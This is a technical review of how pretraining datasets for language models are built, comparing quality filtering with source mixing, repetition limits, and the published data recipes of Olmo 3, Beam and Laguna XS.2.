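The estimate of 10³⁰ operations is a long extrapolation. The full pool is 24,000 times as large as the largest sample, where the billion-parameter model's crossover came at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a billionth of the estimate. Small random samples also contain few duplicates, while the full crawl contains many. This makes the amount of distinct text in the full pool uncertain, though Mohri and colleagues do not expect the duplicates to change their conclusion.

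Mohri and colleagues mainly measure loss, which can favour the whole crawl before benchmarks do. Nait Saada and colleagues found that strict filtering can raise the loss on good text while improving benchmark accuracy. Mohri and colleagues also tested three benchmarks, PIQA, ARC-Easy and Social IQa, and found roughly the same trends, but the results were much noisier. They chose benchmarks with fairly easy questions because the models were too small for harder ones.

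The experiments used only dense models, in which every parameter works on every token. Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some of the parameters for each token and may be affected differently by junk. The experiments also leave out synthetic text and the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The effect of model-written text on the web is also unknown, since the crawl ends before 2023 and probably contains little of it.

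The experiments compare the whole crawl with versions produced by fixed filters, and they weight every remaining page equally. They do not test a dataset that keeps every page but repeats the better ones more often. This mix would include the information in the discarded pages without using most of the training compute on them, and it might outperform both the filtered data and the raw crawl at far fewer than 10³⁰ operations.

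## What can outside sources supply that filtering cannot?

Filtering can only select text that is already in the pool. Some useful text is missing from web pools, some is very rare in them, and some is damaged when a pipeline converts the page to plain text. DCLM found no visible benefit in small-scale experiments from adding curated sources to well-filtered web text, but its tests barely cover code and technical subjects, where such gaps matter most.

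### What a web pool lacks

Common Crawl covers only part of the web, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to limited computing power and site owners who opt out. It also gives priority to sites with high harmonic centrality, which measures how few links separate a site from the rest of the web. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), a study from the Common Crawl Foundation, examined whether the crawler favors high-quality sites. Across 5.7 million sites in a 2024 crawl, the share of a site's known pages that the crawler had fetched was almost unrelated to the share of those pages that passed a quality filter (a correlation of −0.08).

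Ostendorff estimates that each crawl left out tens of millions of high-quality pages whose addresses Common Crawl already knew. The estimate assumes that a site's unfetched pages are as good as its fetched ones, so it may be too high if the crawler fetches the best pages first. A monthly crawl has several billion pages, so the missing ones would add only about 1% to its size, but they would increase its high-quality text by a larger percentage. Collecting them requires a new crawl, which counts as an outside source under DCLM's rules.

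PDFs are a larger gap. They include many reports, government papers and manuals, but Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) puts them at only about 0.6% of the files in recent crawls. Until April 2025, Common Crawl also cut off files at one megabyte. In one 2023 crawl, 25.6% of the PDFs were incomplete, compared with about 2% of the HTML pages. Hugging Face tried to download 303 million damaged files again but recovered only 137 million usable ones, partly because many of the old links were dead. Together with the intact files, these yielded more than 3 trillion tokens in over a thousand languages, not far short of DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion. DCLM's pool has none of this PDF text because Li and colleagues extracted text only from HTML.

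Code repositories and books are harder for a web crawler to collect, because repositories are sets of source files that programmers copy with other tools, and most books are not on open web pages. Dedicated collections fill some of the gap. Stack V2, a code dataset, has about 900 billion tokens. Open book collections, such as Harvard's Institutional Books, are much smaller than the big web datasets.

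Other text reaches the crawl intact but is damaged during extraction. The programs that strip out menus and notices work well on prose but often break code and equations. *AICC* (2025) measured this with edit similarity, a score that is 1 when the extracted text matches the original exactly and close to 0 when almost none of it does.

| Extraction program | Code blocks | Formulas |
|---|---|---|
| resiliparse, used for DCLM | 0.06 | 0.68 |
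| trafilatura, used for RefinedWeb | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| MinerU-HTML, which uses a trained model | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Trafilatura often removes indentation, which can stop a Python program from running. Resiliparse often loses the markers that separate code from the surrounding text, so its score of 0.06 may exaggerate the damage, since the code itself can survive as unmarked text. The comparison also comes from a project that built its own corpus with MinerU-HTML. But *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) notes that the builders of two maths datasets, OpenWebMath and InfiMM-WebMath, both modified resiliparse because general-purpose programs handled equations badly. A quality filter runs after extraction, so it cannot restore a missing equation.

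Most open pipelines for English models discard text in other languages, and classifiers trained on English examples score the remaining non-English text erratically. Ostendorff found that DCLM's classifier gave non-English sites a median score of 0.29 and English sites 0.0005, while a classifier from Nemotron-CC gave non-English sites 0.37 and English sites 0.49. Neither classifier's scores are useful for comparing a German page with an English one. Multilingual classifiers largely fix the scoring, but they cannot add text in a language that few websites use.

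### DCLM's trillion-token run

To train a model for general use, Li and colleagues added two outside datasets to the 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline. StarCoder contains code, and ProofPile2 contains about 55 billion tokens of maths data from arXiv papers, maths web pages and mathematical code. The added sources made up about 7% of the combined 4.1 trillion tokens.

Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on this set for 2 trillion tokens, followed by a final phase on a different mixture of 70% filtered web text and 30% maths. They ran the final phase twice from the same starting point, once for 200 billion tokens and once for 270 billion, and averaged the parameters of the two models. They then trained the averaged model for another 100 billion tokens so that it could handle longer passages.

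| Stage | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| After 2 trillion tokens | Not reported | About 52 |
| After the 200-billion-token final phase | 55.9 | 62.7 |
| After the 270-billion-token final phase | 55.9 | 63.4 |
| Average of the two models | 56.0 | 63.9 |
| After training on longer passages | 57.1 | 63.7 |

These results were strong for the amount of training data. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 57.6 and 66.2, but it trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly six times as many. MMLU rose 11 points during the final phase, but we can't tell how much of that gain came from the maths data, because Li and colleagues did not train a matching model on filtered web text alone. In the final phase they also tightened the filter, keeping the top 7% of pages instead of the top 10%, and lowered the learning rate from about 0.001 to 0.00003.

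Lowering the learning rate probably explains much of the jump. Models usually improve sharply as the rate falls, because smaller adjustments let the parameters settle. An earlier model of the same size had scored 50.8 on MMLU after only 276 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, with its learning rate fully lowered. The new model scored about the same after seven times as many tokens, which suggests that its high learning rate kept most of what it had learned from showing up in its score. With any good data in the final phase, a lot of that learning would probably have shown up.

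The model was still weak at code and maths, which Li and colleagues attribute to their focus on language understanding. It solved only 2.1% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, despite having been trained on roughly 110 billion maths tokens. After instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests and good responses, it solved 52.5%, while its CORE and MMLU scores each fell by one point. Papers and proofs may have prepared the model for this, or the instruction data may have taught it most of the skill directly, but this run can't distinguish between the two explanations. StarCoder's contribution is also unclear from the run, since none of DCLM's 53 tasks requires writing a working program.

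### How much of a scarce source to include

Outside sources are often small, so giving them a larger share of the training mix means the model rereads them more often. In DCLM's longer final phase, 30% of the 270 billion tokens were maths. That is 81 billion tokens, or about 1.5 passes through ProofPile2's 55 billion. If Li and colleagues had kept the maths share at 30% throughout 2.5 trillion tokens, the model would have read the same text 13.6 times. Saving the maths for the end allowed a large share with little repetition. *Olmo 3* instead mixed FineMath, a set of maths web pages, into pretraining. Repeating its 34.1 billion tokens about 4.5 times produced 152 billion, but this was only 2.56% of the pretraining mix. *Olmo 3* advises keeping smaller sources for mid-training, a shorter stage between pretraining and instruction tuning.

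The usual limit of about four passes comes from experiments that repeated the whole training set. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied what happens when only one part of the mixture repeats. They trained more than 2,000 models with 101 to 805 million parameters. In the main experiments, they limited German text to between 50 million and 1 billion tokens and mixed it in many different proportions with English web text that never ran out. They did the same with French, Swahili, maths, Wikipedia and scientific papers.

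The best results on the scarce text came after as many as 15 to 20 passes over it. With 50 million German tokens, the best share of German in the training data was 9.5% for the smallest model and 1.9% for one with 539 million parameters. Each model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so both shares amount to about 20 passes. For the larger model, 1.9% was about the highest share that Sedova and colleagues tested, so the best share could be higher.

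#### A formula for the best share

Sedova and colleagues fitted a formula to these results. Let α be the share of the scarce source, D the token budget and R the number of passes. They first use Muennighoff's formula to convert the repeated tokens into an equivalent number of fresh ones, n_eff. They then add the general text, which never repeats, and predict the loss on the scarce domain:

D_eff = (1 − α) × D + τ × n_eff

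L = E + A / D_eff^a + γ × α

The constant τ is the number of general tokens that one fresh token from the scarce source is worth for predicting text of its own kind. R*, which comes from Muennighoff's formula, sets how quickly repetition loses value. E is the lowest possible loss, and γ adds a penalty that grows with the share. The constants A and a describe how quickly more data lowers the loss.

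The logic is easier to see without the penalty. Each extra scarce token replaces a general one, so raising the share helps for as long as a repeated scarce token is worth more than a fresh general token. In Muennighoff's formula, each pass is worth less than the last, so a repeated token is worth τ × e^(−(R − 1) / R*) general tokens. This falls to 1 when

R = 1 + R* × ln τ

Suppose that τ is 20 and R* is 6, values invented for this example. The best number of passes is then 1 + 6 × 3.0 = 19. For a source of 50 million tokens, that is 9.5% of a 10-billion-token run but under 2% of a 54-billion-token run. The best share falls as the run gets longer, which is why Zhou's short proxy runs gave shares that were far too large. In the measurements, the best number of passes rose somewhat with the budget, so the best share should fall a little more slowly than in this example.

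When fitted to the first half of each training run, the full formula predicted the second half well for German and maths, but less well for quality-filtered text. The shares it recommended were less reliable. They typically wasted 26% of the training tokens, meaning a run with the ideal share would have reached the same loss with 26% fewer. A formula that counted repeated tokens as fresh wasted 88%. When Sedova and colleagues applied their formula to a larger model than any it was fitted to, the waste was 24% for maths but 58% for German. The formula is therefore a good way to choose which shares to test, but it can't yet replace the tests.

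Model size also limits the result, since all of Sedova's models had fewer than a billion parameters. Zhou's largest model, with 1.17 billion parameters, did best after about five passes over its scarce source, far fewer than 20. But it trained on only about 3 tokens per parameter, compared with 100 in Sedova's main experiments. Small production models often train on hundreds of tokens per parameter, so their conditions are closer to Sedova's than to Zhou's.

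#### Specialist data during pretraining

Experiments from March 2026 tested the same idea on a billion-parameter model. The researchers used three specialist datasets of about 300 million tokens each, covering chemistry, symbolic music and mathematical proofs. They mixed each one into up to 200 billion tokens of general text for pretraining, then fine-tuned the model on the specialist data alone. For comparison, they fine-tuned a model pretrained without the specialist data.

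For the music data, the best share fell as the token budget grew.

| Token budget | Best share of music | Passes over the music data |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30B | 10% | Up to 10 |
| 200B | 2–5% | 13–33 |
| Over 240B | 2% | 16 or more |

The cause was overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and gets worse at predicting new ones. With a 10% share, loss on unseen music began to rise at about 50 billion tokens, after about 17 passes. With a 5% share, loss was still among the lowest at 200 billion tokens, after 33 passes. In Sedova's experiments, the number of passes alone determined when overfitting began, but here a lower share also seems to have delayed it, possibly because the model reads more general text between passes.

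Mixing also allowed more passes over the specialist data before overfitting than fine-tuning did. The models trained only on specialist text began to overfit after about five passes. The general text in a mixture slows memorisation.

Very small datasets need different treatment because even a 0.1% share of 200 billion tokens repeats a 3-million-token dataset 67 times, and the benefit disappeared or reversed in long runs. For a 30-million-token dataset, it worked better to mix in a 1% share only during the last 20 billion tokens, which gives about seven passes. The same schedule still repeated a 3-million-token dataset 67 times and caused too much overfitting.

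The gains were largest for text unlike the web. Mixing lowered the final loss by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. These percentages are small, but a model without the mixed-in data needed between 1.4 and 1.75 times as many pretraining tokens to reach the same loss. In a more controlled experiment on English-to-Japanese translation, the gain from mixing in translated sentence pairs rose from about 2% to about 5% as the share of ordinary Japanese text in pretraining fell from 10% to 0.1%. This is some of the most direct evidence for outside sources, because it shows that they help more when the model has seen less similar text.

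#### What the rest of the model pays

The best share for a scarce source may not be best for the whole model. In Sedova's smallest model, increasing the German supply from 50 million to 1 billion tokens, with the best share each time, raised average accuracy on seven German tests from 37.2% to 38.6% but lowered accuracy on the English versions from 43.7% to 39.7%. A developer who cares equally about both languages would choose a lower German share than the formula recommends.

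A single rule for all sources works poorly when more than one is scarce. Sedova and colleagues found that choosing the number of passes separately for each source, 35 for Wikipedia and 17 for a set of scientific papers, beat the best mixture with shares proportional to size. Xu and Zheng (2026), in *Everything in Moderation*, found that balance also mattered in mid-training on five kinds of logic puzzle. Each kind did best with between 10% and 40% of the puzzle tokens, and none did best with the largest share tested. That study used generated puzzles and about 1.5 billion training tokens, so its percentages probably don't carry over to pretraining.

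A developer can also make a scarce source larger by defining it more loosely. Sedova and colleagues ranked a sample of DCLM's data by classifier score and compared the top 1%, which was 26 million tokens, with wider bands of slightly lower-scoring text. After 30 billion training tokens, the best loss was 2.80 with the top 1% and 2.33 with text between the 90th and 99th percentiles. The wider band lost its advantage when every band had ten times as much text.

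### Could a targeted filter find it in the crawl?

Much of what developers add from outside may already be in the crawl but missed by general quality filters. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) lists projects that instead trained classifiers to find web code or medical pages. The web has also yielded large maths datasets. *MegaMath* (2025) converted equations into a standard notation before extraction, and its web portion has 264 billion tokens. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues, 2025) collected 133 billion tokens from Common Crawl, more than twice the size of ProofPile2.

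Finding these pages takes more than setting a threshold, because maths makes up less than 1% of the crawl. Suppose the share is 0.5%, and a classifier accepts 90% of the maths pages and wrongly accepts 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 pages, it accepts 450 maths pages and 995 others, so only 31% of the pages it accepts are maths. When Mahabadi and colleagues tried a fast classifier, every attempt to catch more technical pages let in far more irrelevant ones.

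They instead took page addresses from four existing maths datasets and retrieved the original HTML from 98 crawls, which gave them 230 million pages. Lynx, a text-only browser, turned each page into text with its equations and code layout intact. A 14-billion-parameter language model then removed menus, corrected errors and put the formulas into one notation. Scoring and deduplication left 101 million documents.

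To test the result, they continued training an 8-billion-parameter model for 300 billion tokens, 30% of them maths. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 44.2% with the new data, 34.6% with FineMath and 31.6% with the web portion of MegaMath. Repetition might explain some of FineMath's deficit, since 90 billion maths tokens is about 2.6 passes over its 34 billion. It can't explain the lower score for MegaMath, because training covered only a third of its web text. The new dataset took its page addresses from these older ones, so better extraction and cleaning probably account for much of the gain. Coding scores also improved, which Mahabadi and colleagues attribute to about 4.3 million documents with intact code.

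This is strong evidence against the claim that maths has to come from outside sources. But the method went beyond filtering, since a language model also rewrote parts of the text. Mahabadi and colleagues then used mixing to raise maths from under 1% of the crawl to 30% of the training tokens. A targeted filter can create a new source, but the developer still has to choose how much of the training mix it makes up.

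Targeted filtering works less well for other kinds of content. Web pages contain many code snippets and tutorials but few complete programs whose files depend on one another, so repositories are still the better source for those. A filter also can't recover books that were never online, or PDFs that Common Crawl cut off and whose links no longer work. For a small language, even a classifier that finds every page in the crawl might leave a developer with too little text, in which case training on the same text 15 or 20 times becomes worthwhile.

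Collecting data outside the crawl can add a large supply of scientific text. *Olmo 3* draws on 101 million academic PDFs, which Hugging Face notes did not come from Common Crawl. They contain 972 billion tokens, about 18 times as many as ProofPile2. That is enough to fill a tenth of a 6-trillion-token training run with more than a third left over.

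## How do recent model builders combine the two?

A simple way to combine filtering and mixing is to apply one quality cut-off to the web text and then add fixed amounts of other sources, as Li and colleagues did for DCLM's trillion-token run. The Allen Institute for AI used the same method for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a model trained on a given text, describes the mix as DCLM-Baseline plus six smaller sources of academic papers, maths, encyclopaedia articles and code. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on this mix once, for 4 trillion tokens. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on 6 trillion tokens, which is 1.5 passes over the mix, and web pages that met the cut-off were repeated equally often regardless of quality.

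Since then, three teams have published recipes detailed enough to follow from raw text to training run: the Allen Institute (Olmo 3, December 2025), Poolside (Laguna, May 2026) and Reflection AI (Beam, November 2026). All three trained on so many tokens that a strict filter would have left them short of text. DCLM's pools hold about 7 tokens for each training token even after heuristic filtering, while Olmo 3's cleaned pool holds only 1.6.

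### One quality curve per topic in Olmo 3

The Olmo 3 team cleaned its web text before deciding on proportions. Its heuristic rules left 38.7 billion documents. Removing exact copies reduced these to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies reduced them to 9.8 billion. A third pass looked for passages of at least 500 bytes that occurred more than once and deleted most of the repeats, which were largely headers, footers and other boilerplate. This removed another 14% of the text and left 8.1 trillion tokens. Fang and colleagues had suggested that pages with many copies tend to be better, but the team deliberately discarded this signal so that it could choose for itself which pages to repeat.

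Two fast classifiers then labelled every page. The first assigns each page one of WebOrganizer's 24 topics and matches the reference labels 76% of the time. The second scores quality and follows DCLM's recipe, with two sets of chatbot conversations added to the good examples. The team split each topic's pages into 20 bands by quality score, which gives 480 groups.

The topic shares came from Olmix, the regression search over small training runs, which gave much more weight to science and software development. In tests with one-billion-parameter models, the new shares lowered the error by an average of 0.056 bits per byte across 54 tasks, though 13 of them got worse, none by more than 0.035. The team ran the search on DCLM-Baseline because it was still building its own web pool. The shares therefore come from text that a strict filter had already selected, and the team expected them to carry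 over to a pool with many weaker pages.

A topic's share fixes how many tokens to take from it but not which ones. For that, the team gave each topic a curve that sets how many copies of a page to include, depending on its quality percentile x (0 for the worst page and 1 for the best):

copies(x) = C × (x − a)^p × e^(λ(x − a)) for x ≥ a, and 0 for x < a

The constant a is 0.4, which drops the worst 40% of every topic. A program sets C, p and λ for each topic so that the area under the curve equals the tokens required divided by the tokens available, and so that the best band averages at most seven copies.

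Suppose a topic has 100 billion tokens and the mixture calls for 55 billion, roughly the ratio for Olmo 3's web text as a whole. A single cut-off would take the top 55% once. A curve that reaches the limit takes 5 billion tokens of good pages seven times, which makes 35 billion, and draws the other 20 billion from the 55 billion tokens in the middle bands. The model then trains on at most 25 billion distinct tokens instead of 55 billion, even though the topic has enough text to avoid repetition.

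#### Why the limit matters

Without a limit on repetition, a steep enough curve could fill a topic's whole quota with copies of a few excellent pages. Even with the limit, the top 5% of the web pool could supply up to 2.8 trillion of the 4.5 trillion web tokens. *Olmo 3* describes the limit of seven as an empirical choice. It is higher than the usual rule of about four passes, but it applies only to the best band.

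Limits on repetition also change the topic shares. When Chen, Murray and colleagues loosened the limit in the search itself from two passes to no limit, the share of software-development pages rose steadily and the share of literature fell. Literature received a large share under tight limits mainly because the more useful topics had run out.

#### What the team tested

Of anything in the three reports, the Olmo 3 appendix comes closest to a controlled test of filtering and mixing together. The team trained one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each and measured bits per byte on the correct answers, where lower is better.

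| How the team chose the text | Question answering | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic shares only | 1.005 | 0.778 | 0.872 |
| Quality curve only | 1.022 | 0.821 | 0.809 |
| Average of those two selections | 1.004 | 0.792 | 0.828 |
| A curve fitted to each topic's share (Olmo 3) | 0.993 | 0.758 | 0.783 |

Topic shares helped more than the quality curve with questions and maths, but less with code. Fitting a curve to each topic's share beat the better of the two by 1.2% on questions, 2.6% on maths and 3.2% on code. These gains are modest and come from single runs, but all three are positive. Averaging the two selections gained almost nothing over the better one on any ability, so the way of combining them matters.

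The team also compared the curve with plain cut-offs that kept the top 50%, 30%, 10% or 5% of pages. The curve did better on all three abilities, scoring 0.719 on code, where lower is better, against 0.880 for the best cut-off. This comparison is less convincing, because the filtered runs repeated their pages up to 11 times to imitate the full-length run, while the team built the curve's selection directly at 100 billion tokens. The curve's run may therefore have had more distinct text. The set-up also differed from that of the other experiment, where the quality curve alone scored 0.809 on code.

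#### Code, papers and Wikipedia

The same search set the shares of the other sources.

| Source | Available tokens | Training tokens | Passes | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14T | 4.51T | 0.55 | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972B | 805B | 0.83 | 13.6% |
| GitHub code | 137B | 409B | 3.0 | 6.9% |
| Maths web pages | 34.1B | 152B | 4.5 | 2.6% |
| arXiv papers | 21.4B | 50.8B | 2.4 | 0.9% |
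| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7B | 2.5B | 0.7 | 0.04% |

Training uses less than one full pass over Wikipedia, which Gao and colleagues had repeated three times in The Pile. The PDFs came from the institute's own crawler, which collected 238 million files. The team extracted the text, removed duplicates, filtered for personal information and applied a few rules, which left 108 million files. It then sorted these into the same 24 topics as the web pages. For code, the team fixed a test mixture of 75% web text and 25% code and searched only for the best split between programming languages. The best split favoured Python over Java and Markdown.

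To test a candidate source for the 100-billion-token mid-training stage, the team usually trained one model on 5 billion tokens from the source plus 5 billion of web text, and compared it with a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. This tests mixing at equal compute and can show losses as well as gains. For example, synthetic problems modelled on the MATH training questions raised accuracy on that benchmark by 13 points but lowered MMLU by about two.

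### Separate filters for each domain in Beam

Reflection AI divided its web text by subject much earlier in its pipeline. Its Beam model has open weights and 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for each token. The web text began as 245 billion raw pages from commercial suppliers and Common Crawl, and removing exact copies left 97 billion. Three small classifiers then tested each page for maths, code and other technical content, in that order, and sent it to the first domain it matched. A language detector divided the rest into English and non-English. After this split, the engineers removed near-copies and applied quality rules separately in each domain. The table shows trillions of tokens at each stage and omits the non-English pages, which had their own pipeline.

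| Domain | After sorting | Near-copies removed | Rules applied | Classifier applied | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 35% |
| Code | 2.42 | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 19% |
| Other technical | 6.91 | 3.99 | 3.38 | 2.29 | 33% |
| General English | 100.8 | 47.0 | 14.9 | 6.7 | 7% |

The three technical domains made up 9% of these tokens after sorting and 31% at the end, because the filters were gentler on technical pages. Choosing separate filters is therefore also a decision about the mix, even before anyone sets proportions.

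Reflection sorted first because standard heuristic rules would have removed 80–88% of its technical web sets. That loss comes to about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of the 13.7 trillion distinct tokens in the final mix. Reflection had already judged those pages good by its own rules, so the loss measures how strongly the two filters disagree. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives no result for a model trained without those pages, so it doesn't show how much they helped.

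#### Trading volume for quality

To choose rules for a domain, the engineers had a language model grade thousands of its pages from 0 to 4 and measured each candidate rule by its efficiency:

efficiency = (average grade of the kept text − average grade of all the text) / share of tokens removed

If the average grade is 1.2, a rule that removes 25% of the tokens and raises the average to 1.5 has an efficiency of 0.3 / 0.25 = 1.2. A rule that removes 10% and raises it to 1.35 has an efficiency of 1.5, so it is the better first choice although it raises the average less. Random deletion has an expected efficiency of zero. The engineers used a program to try every rule with one or two conditions, read what the best ones would delete, and repeated this until further rules removed too much text for too little gain.

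For general English text, they then ranked pages with a new quality classifier. They measured its compute efficiency, the compute a baseline recipe would need to reach a given loss divided by the compute used. With DCLM's classifier as the baseline, the new one scored 1.35, so reaching the same loss with DCLM's would take about 35% more compute. They treated differences below 5% as noise.

Reflection's classifier also agreed better with quality judgements than DCLM's, and the classifiers ranked in the same order on both tests. Li and colleagues had found no such link between agreement and results. The findings may differ because Li and colleagues used benchmark scores, while Reflection used loss on its own set of web pages. That set could favour a classifier trained on Reflection's idea of a good page.

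The engineers also tested how much of the ranked text to keep. They divided it into 20 bands and trained models of increasing size on the top few. Keeping three bands was best for the smallest models and six for the largest, which fits the earlier evidence that filters should loosen as compute grows. For the full run, which was far larger than any of these tests, they extrapolated to nine bands, or 45% of the tokens. They repeated the better bands more often, up to about twice, with an average of 1.5. This schedule was about 10% more compute-efficient than repeating all nine bands equally. It is much flatter than Olmo 3's, which allows seven copies.

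#### A mixture with repetition built in

Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens drawn from 13.7 trillion distinct ones.

| Category | Distinct tokens | Training tokens | Share of the mix | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English web | 5.5T | 8.3T | 35.0% | 1.5 |
| Other languages | 1.7T | 1.2T | 5.0% | 0.7 |
| Code | 3.6T | 8.4T | 35.5% | 2.3 |
| Science, technology and maths | 2.7T | 5.7T | 23.9% | 2.1 |
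| Other | 0.2T | 0.2T | 0.7% | 0.8 |

Training used the average token 1.7 times, so Reflection could not avoid repetition whatever it filtered out. This makes the technical pages that standard rules would have deleted more valuable. Code and science together have 6.3 trillion distinct tokens and fill 14.1 trillion training tokens, an average of 2.2 passes. Without the 1.8 trillion tokens from those pages, the same shares would have required 3.1 passes.

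Reflection tested changes to the mixture, first one at a time and then in bundles, on models ranging from roughly 0.3 to 6 billion active parameters. It kept the changes that improved compute efficiency without hurting benchmark results. To avoid the repetition mismatch that Zhou and colleagues studied, it shrank each source in proportion to the length of the test run.

The code category combines web pages about programming with source files and notebooks. Reflection removed restrictively licensed files, machine-generated code and data dumps, and set separate size and line-length limits for each programming language. It also reduced the share of over-represented languages and of markup and configuration files, which is mixing within a single source.

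PDFs make up a large fraction of Reflection's corpus, and a vision model transcribed them into text. Such models sometimes repeat a line over and over, especially on blank or faded pages. Reflection trained a detector for these loops, which caught 99.3% of severe cases and wrongly flagged 0.06% of clean pages. Reflection then dropped any document in which more than a tenth of the pages contained loops. In its experiments, better filtering of PDFs gave gains comparable to those from adding more PDFs, mostly in maths and science.

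### Fewer rejections and a searched mixture in Laguna

The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) covers two models from Poolside, a company that builds coding models. Each was trained on more than 30 trillion tokens from a pool of about 27 trillion distinct ones. For the first, Laguna M.1, Poolside filtered web text strictly and set the mixture by hand. As a result, the small, high-value sets were repeated too often and the training tokens were poorly divided between sources. Poolside changed three things for the second model, Laguna XS.2, which has 33.4 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active.

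First, Poolside stopped using the filter to pick the best pages. An annotation model rates each page on several properties, such as educational value, information density and commercial bias. Poolside combines the ratings into one score and rejects only the pages it is confident are noise, 25.8% of the total. This recovered about 34% of the good documents that its older rules had thrown away. The remaining pages go into quality buckets, and the sampler draws more from the better ones. To set the boundaries between buckets, Poolside made blind comparisons of pairs of documents near each candidate threshold and looked for thresholds where the two sides were distinguishable.

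Poolside had language models rewrite existing documents in new forms, for example by turning code into code with explanations. This lets the developer train on a new version of a good document instead of repeating the original or adding a worse one. Synthetic text made up about 13% of the training mix.

Third, Poolside replaced its hand-set mixture with one from AutoMixer, a regression search like the one behind Olmo 3. For each search, it trains about 60 small models, with roughly 0.5 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens each, on random variations of the hand-made mixture. The search covers more than 50 groups of data. Poolside fits a separate predictor for each ability, such as coding or mathematical reasoning, and looks for the mixture x that maximises

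Σ w_j f_j(x) − λ × KL(x ‖ x₀)

Here f_j(x) is the predicted score on ability j, and w_j is the importance Poolside gives it. KL(x ‖ x₀) measures how far x departs from the hand-made mixture x₀, and λ sets the penalty for departing. The search also sets a hard limit on the total change. With more than 50 groups, the 3 × (m + 1) rule from Olmix would require more than 150 runs, so 60 seems low. Staying close to x₀ probably prevents serious errors, but it also means the search can only refine Poolside's original judgement. By the usual formula for training operations, one search takes at most about 2% of the compute for XS.2.

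To measure the effect, Poolside trained 3-billion-parameter models on 1.5 trillion tokens with the old and new mixtures.

| Type of test | Benchmark | Relative change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Search target, code | HumanEval+ | +43% |
| Search target, code | MBPP+ | +15% |
| Search target, maths | GSM8K | +41% |
| Search target, knowledge | MMLU | +5% |
| Not used in the search, code | LiveCodeBench | +39% |
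| Not used in the search, maths | MATH | +25% |
| Common sense and school science | ARC-Challenge | −6.8% |
| Common sense and school science | HellaSwag | −1.3% |

These are relative changes without the underlying scores, so +43% could mean a rise from 10 to 14 points or from 50 to 72. Still, the gains on coding and maths tests outside the search are large, and they come from a test run 15 times as long as Olmo 3's. They show that the mixture did not overfit particular benchmarks, but because those tests mostly resemble the targets, they don't show that the model improved in general. The losses on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag suggest that the model did not improve in general, as one would expect from a search that favours coding.

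The final mixture for XS.2 is 30.6% raw code, 25.4% synthetic text and text that combines code with prose, 25.2% web pages, 9.0% maths and 6.6% general knowledge. Instruction-style data, papers and books fill the remaining 3.2%.

### How the three recipes compare

| | Olmo 3 | Beam | Laguna XS.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division of web text | 24 topics with 20 quality bands each, after general rules | Five domains before any rules, then 20 quality bands for general English | Quality buckets, after removal of clear noise |
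| Web text rejected by quality score | Lowest 40% of each topic | Lowest 55% of general English, after rules | 25.8% of pages |
| Choice of proportions | Search with small models | Proposed changes tested on progressively larger models | Search with small models, near a hand-made mixture |
| Share of general web text | 76% | 40% | 25% |
| Main measure | Bits per byte on correct answers | Loss on held-out web pages and code | Benchmark scores |

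In each recipe, developers reject text page by page, repeat it by quality band, and set its proportions by topic or source. Quality-weighted sampling is itself a kind of mixing, in which each quality band is a domain and the bands that the developer filters out get a weight of zero. Combining filtering with mixing goes somewhat beyond what either method can do alone, because a developer can favour good pages over bad ones and science over shopping at the same time.

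The order of the steps matters most for technical text. The Olmo 3 team applied general rules to the whole crawl before sorting it into topics, so raising a topic's weight could not bring back a formula-heavy page that the rules had deleted. If those rules removed anything close to the 80–88% that Reflection measured, the science topics contained only a small fraction of the technical web. PDFs and specially extracted maths pages may have replaced some of what was lost.

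The web shares of 76%, 40% and 25% are not directly comparable. Reflection and Poolside built their models mainly for coding, while the Olmo 3 team optimised for average performance across questions, maths and code. Beam's 40% also excludes technical web pages, which Reflection counts under code and science.

### What such reports cannot show

None of the three teams trained a full-size model with only its filter or only its mixture. Olmo 3's four-way comparison used one-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens, about 2% of the final training budget. Beam's tests isolate the treatment of English web text, but no published run compares sorting by domain first with a standard pipeline. Poolside measured the new mixture separately but gives no such figures for the looser web filter or the synthetic text, and it changed the model's architecture at the same time. The three models' final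 benchmark results are therefore weak evidence about their data recipes.

At full scale, Reflection could check only whether Beam reached the loss predicted from its small models, and it did. This suggests that the recipe as a whole behaved as expected with more compute, but not that each choice in it was still the best.

The Japanese project *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) offers a rare test of a stricter filter on a mid-sized model. The team trained Japanese and English models, and chose their first mixture by training a 7.7-billion-parameter model on each of 13 hand-picked candidates for 400 billion tokens. The chosen mixture samples the best band of English web text four times as heavily as the middle band and drops the lowest, which makes it a three-step version of a quality curve. It also raises the share of Japanese from 3.5% to about 16%.

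Partway through training, the team tested five further changes in eight runs of about 210 billion tokens, each with a different combination. Adding a set of maths pages was the only change with a clear benefit, and only on one of the two test suites. Halving the weight of the best English band and dropping the middle band had no detectable effect on either suite. With only eight runs, the team could easily have missed a small effect, and it could not separate the effect of one change from the interaction of two others. But the result suggests that, at this scale, adding the right source can matter more than adjusting the filter.

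Nobody has run full-scale controls because they require too much compute. Beam's pretraining took nearly four weeks on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips, and a filter-only or mix-only version would have required the same amount of compute again.
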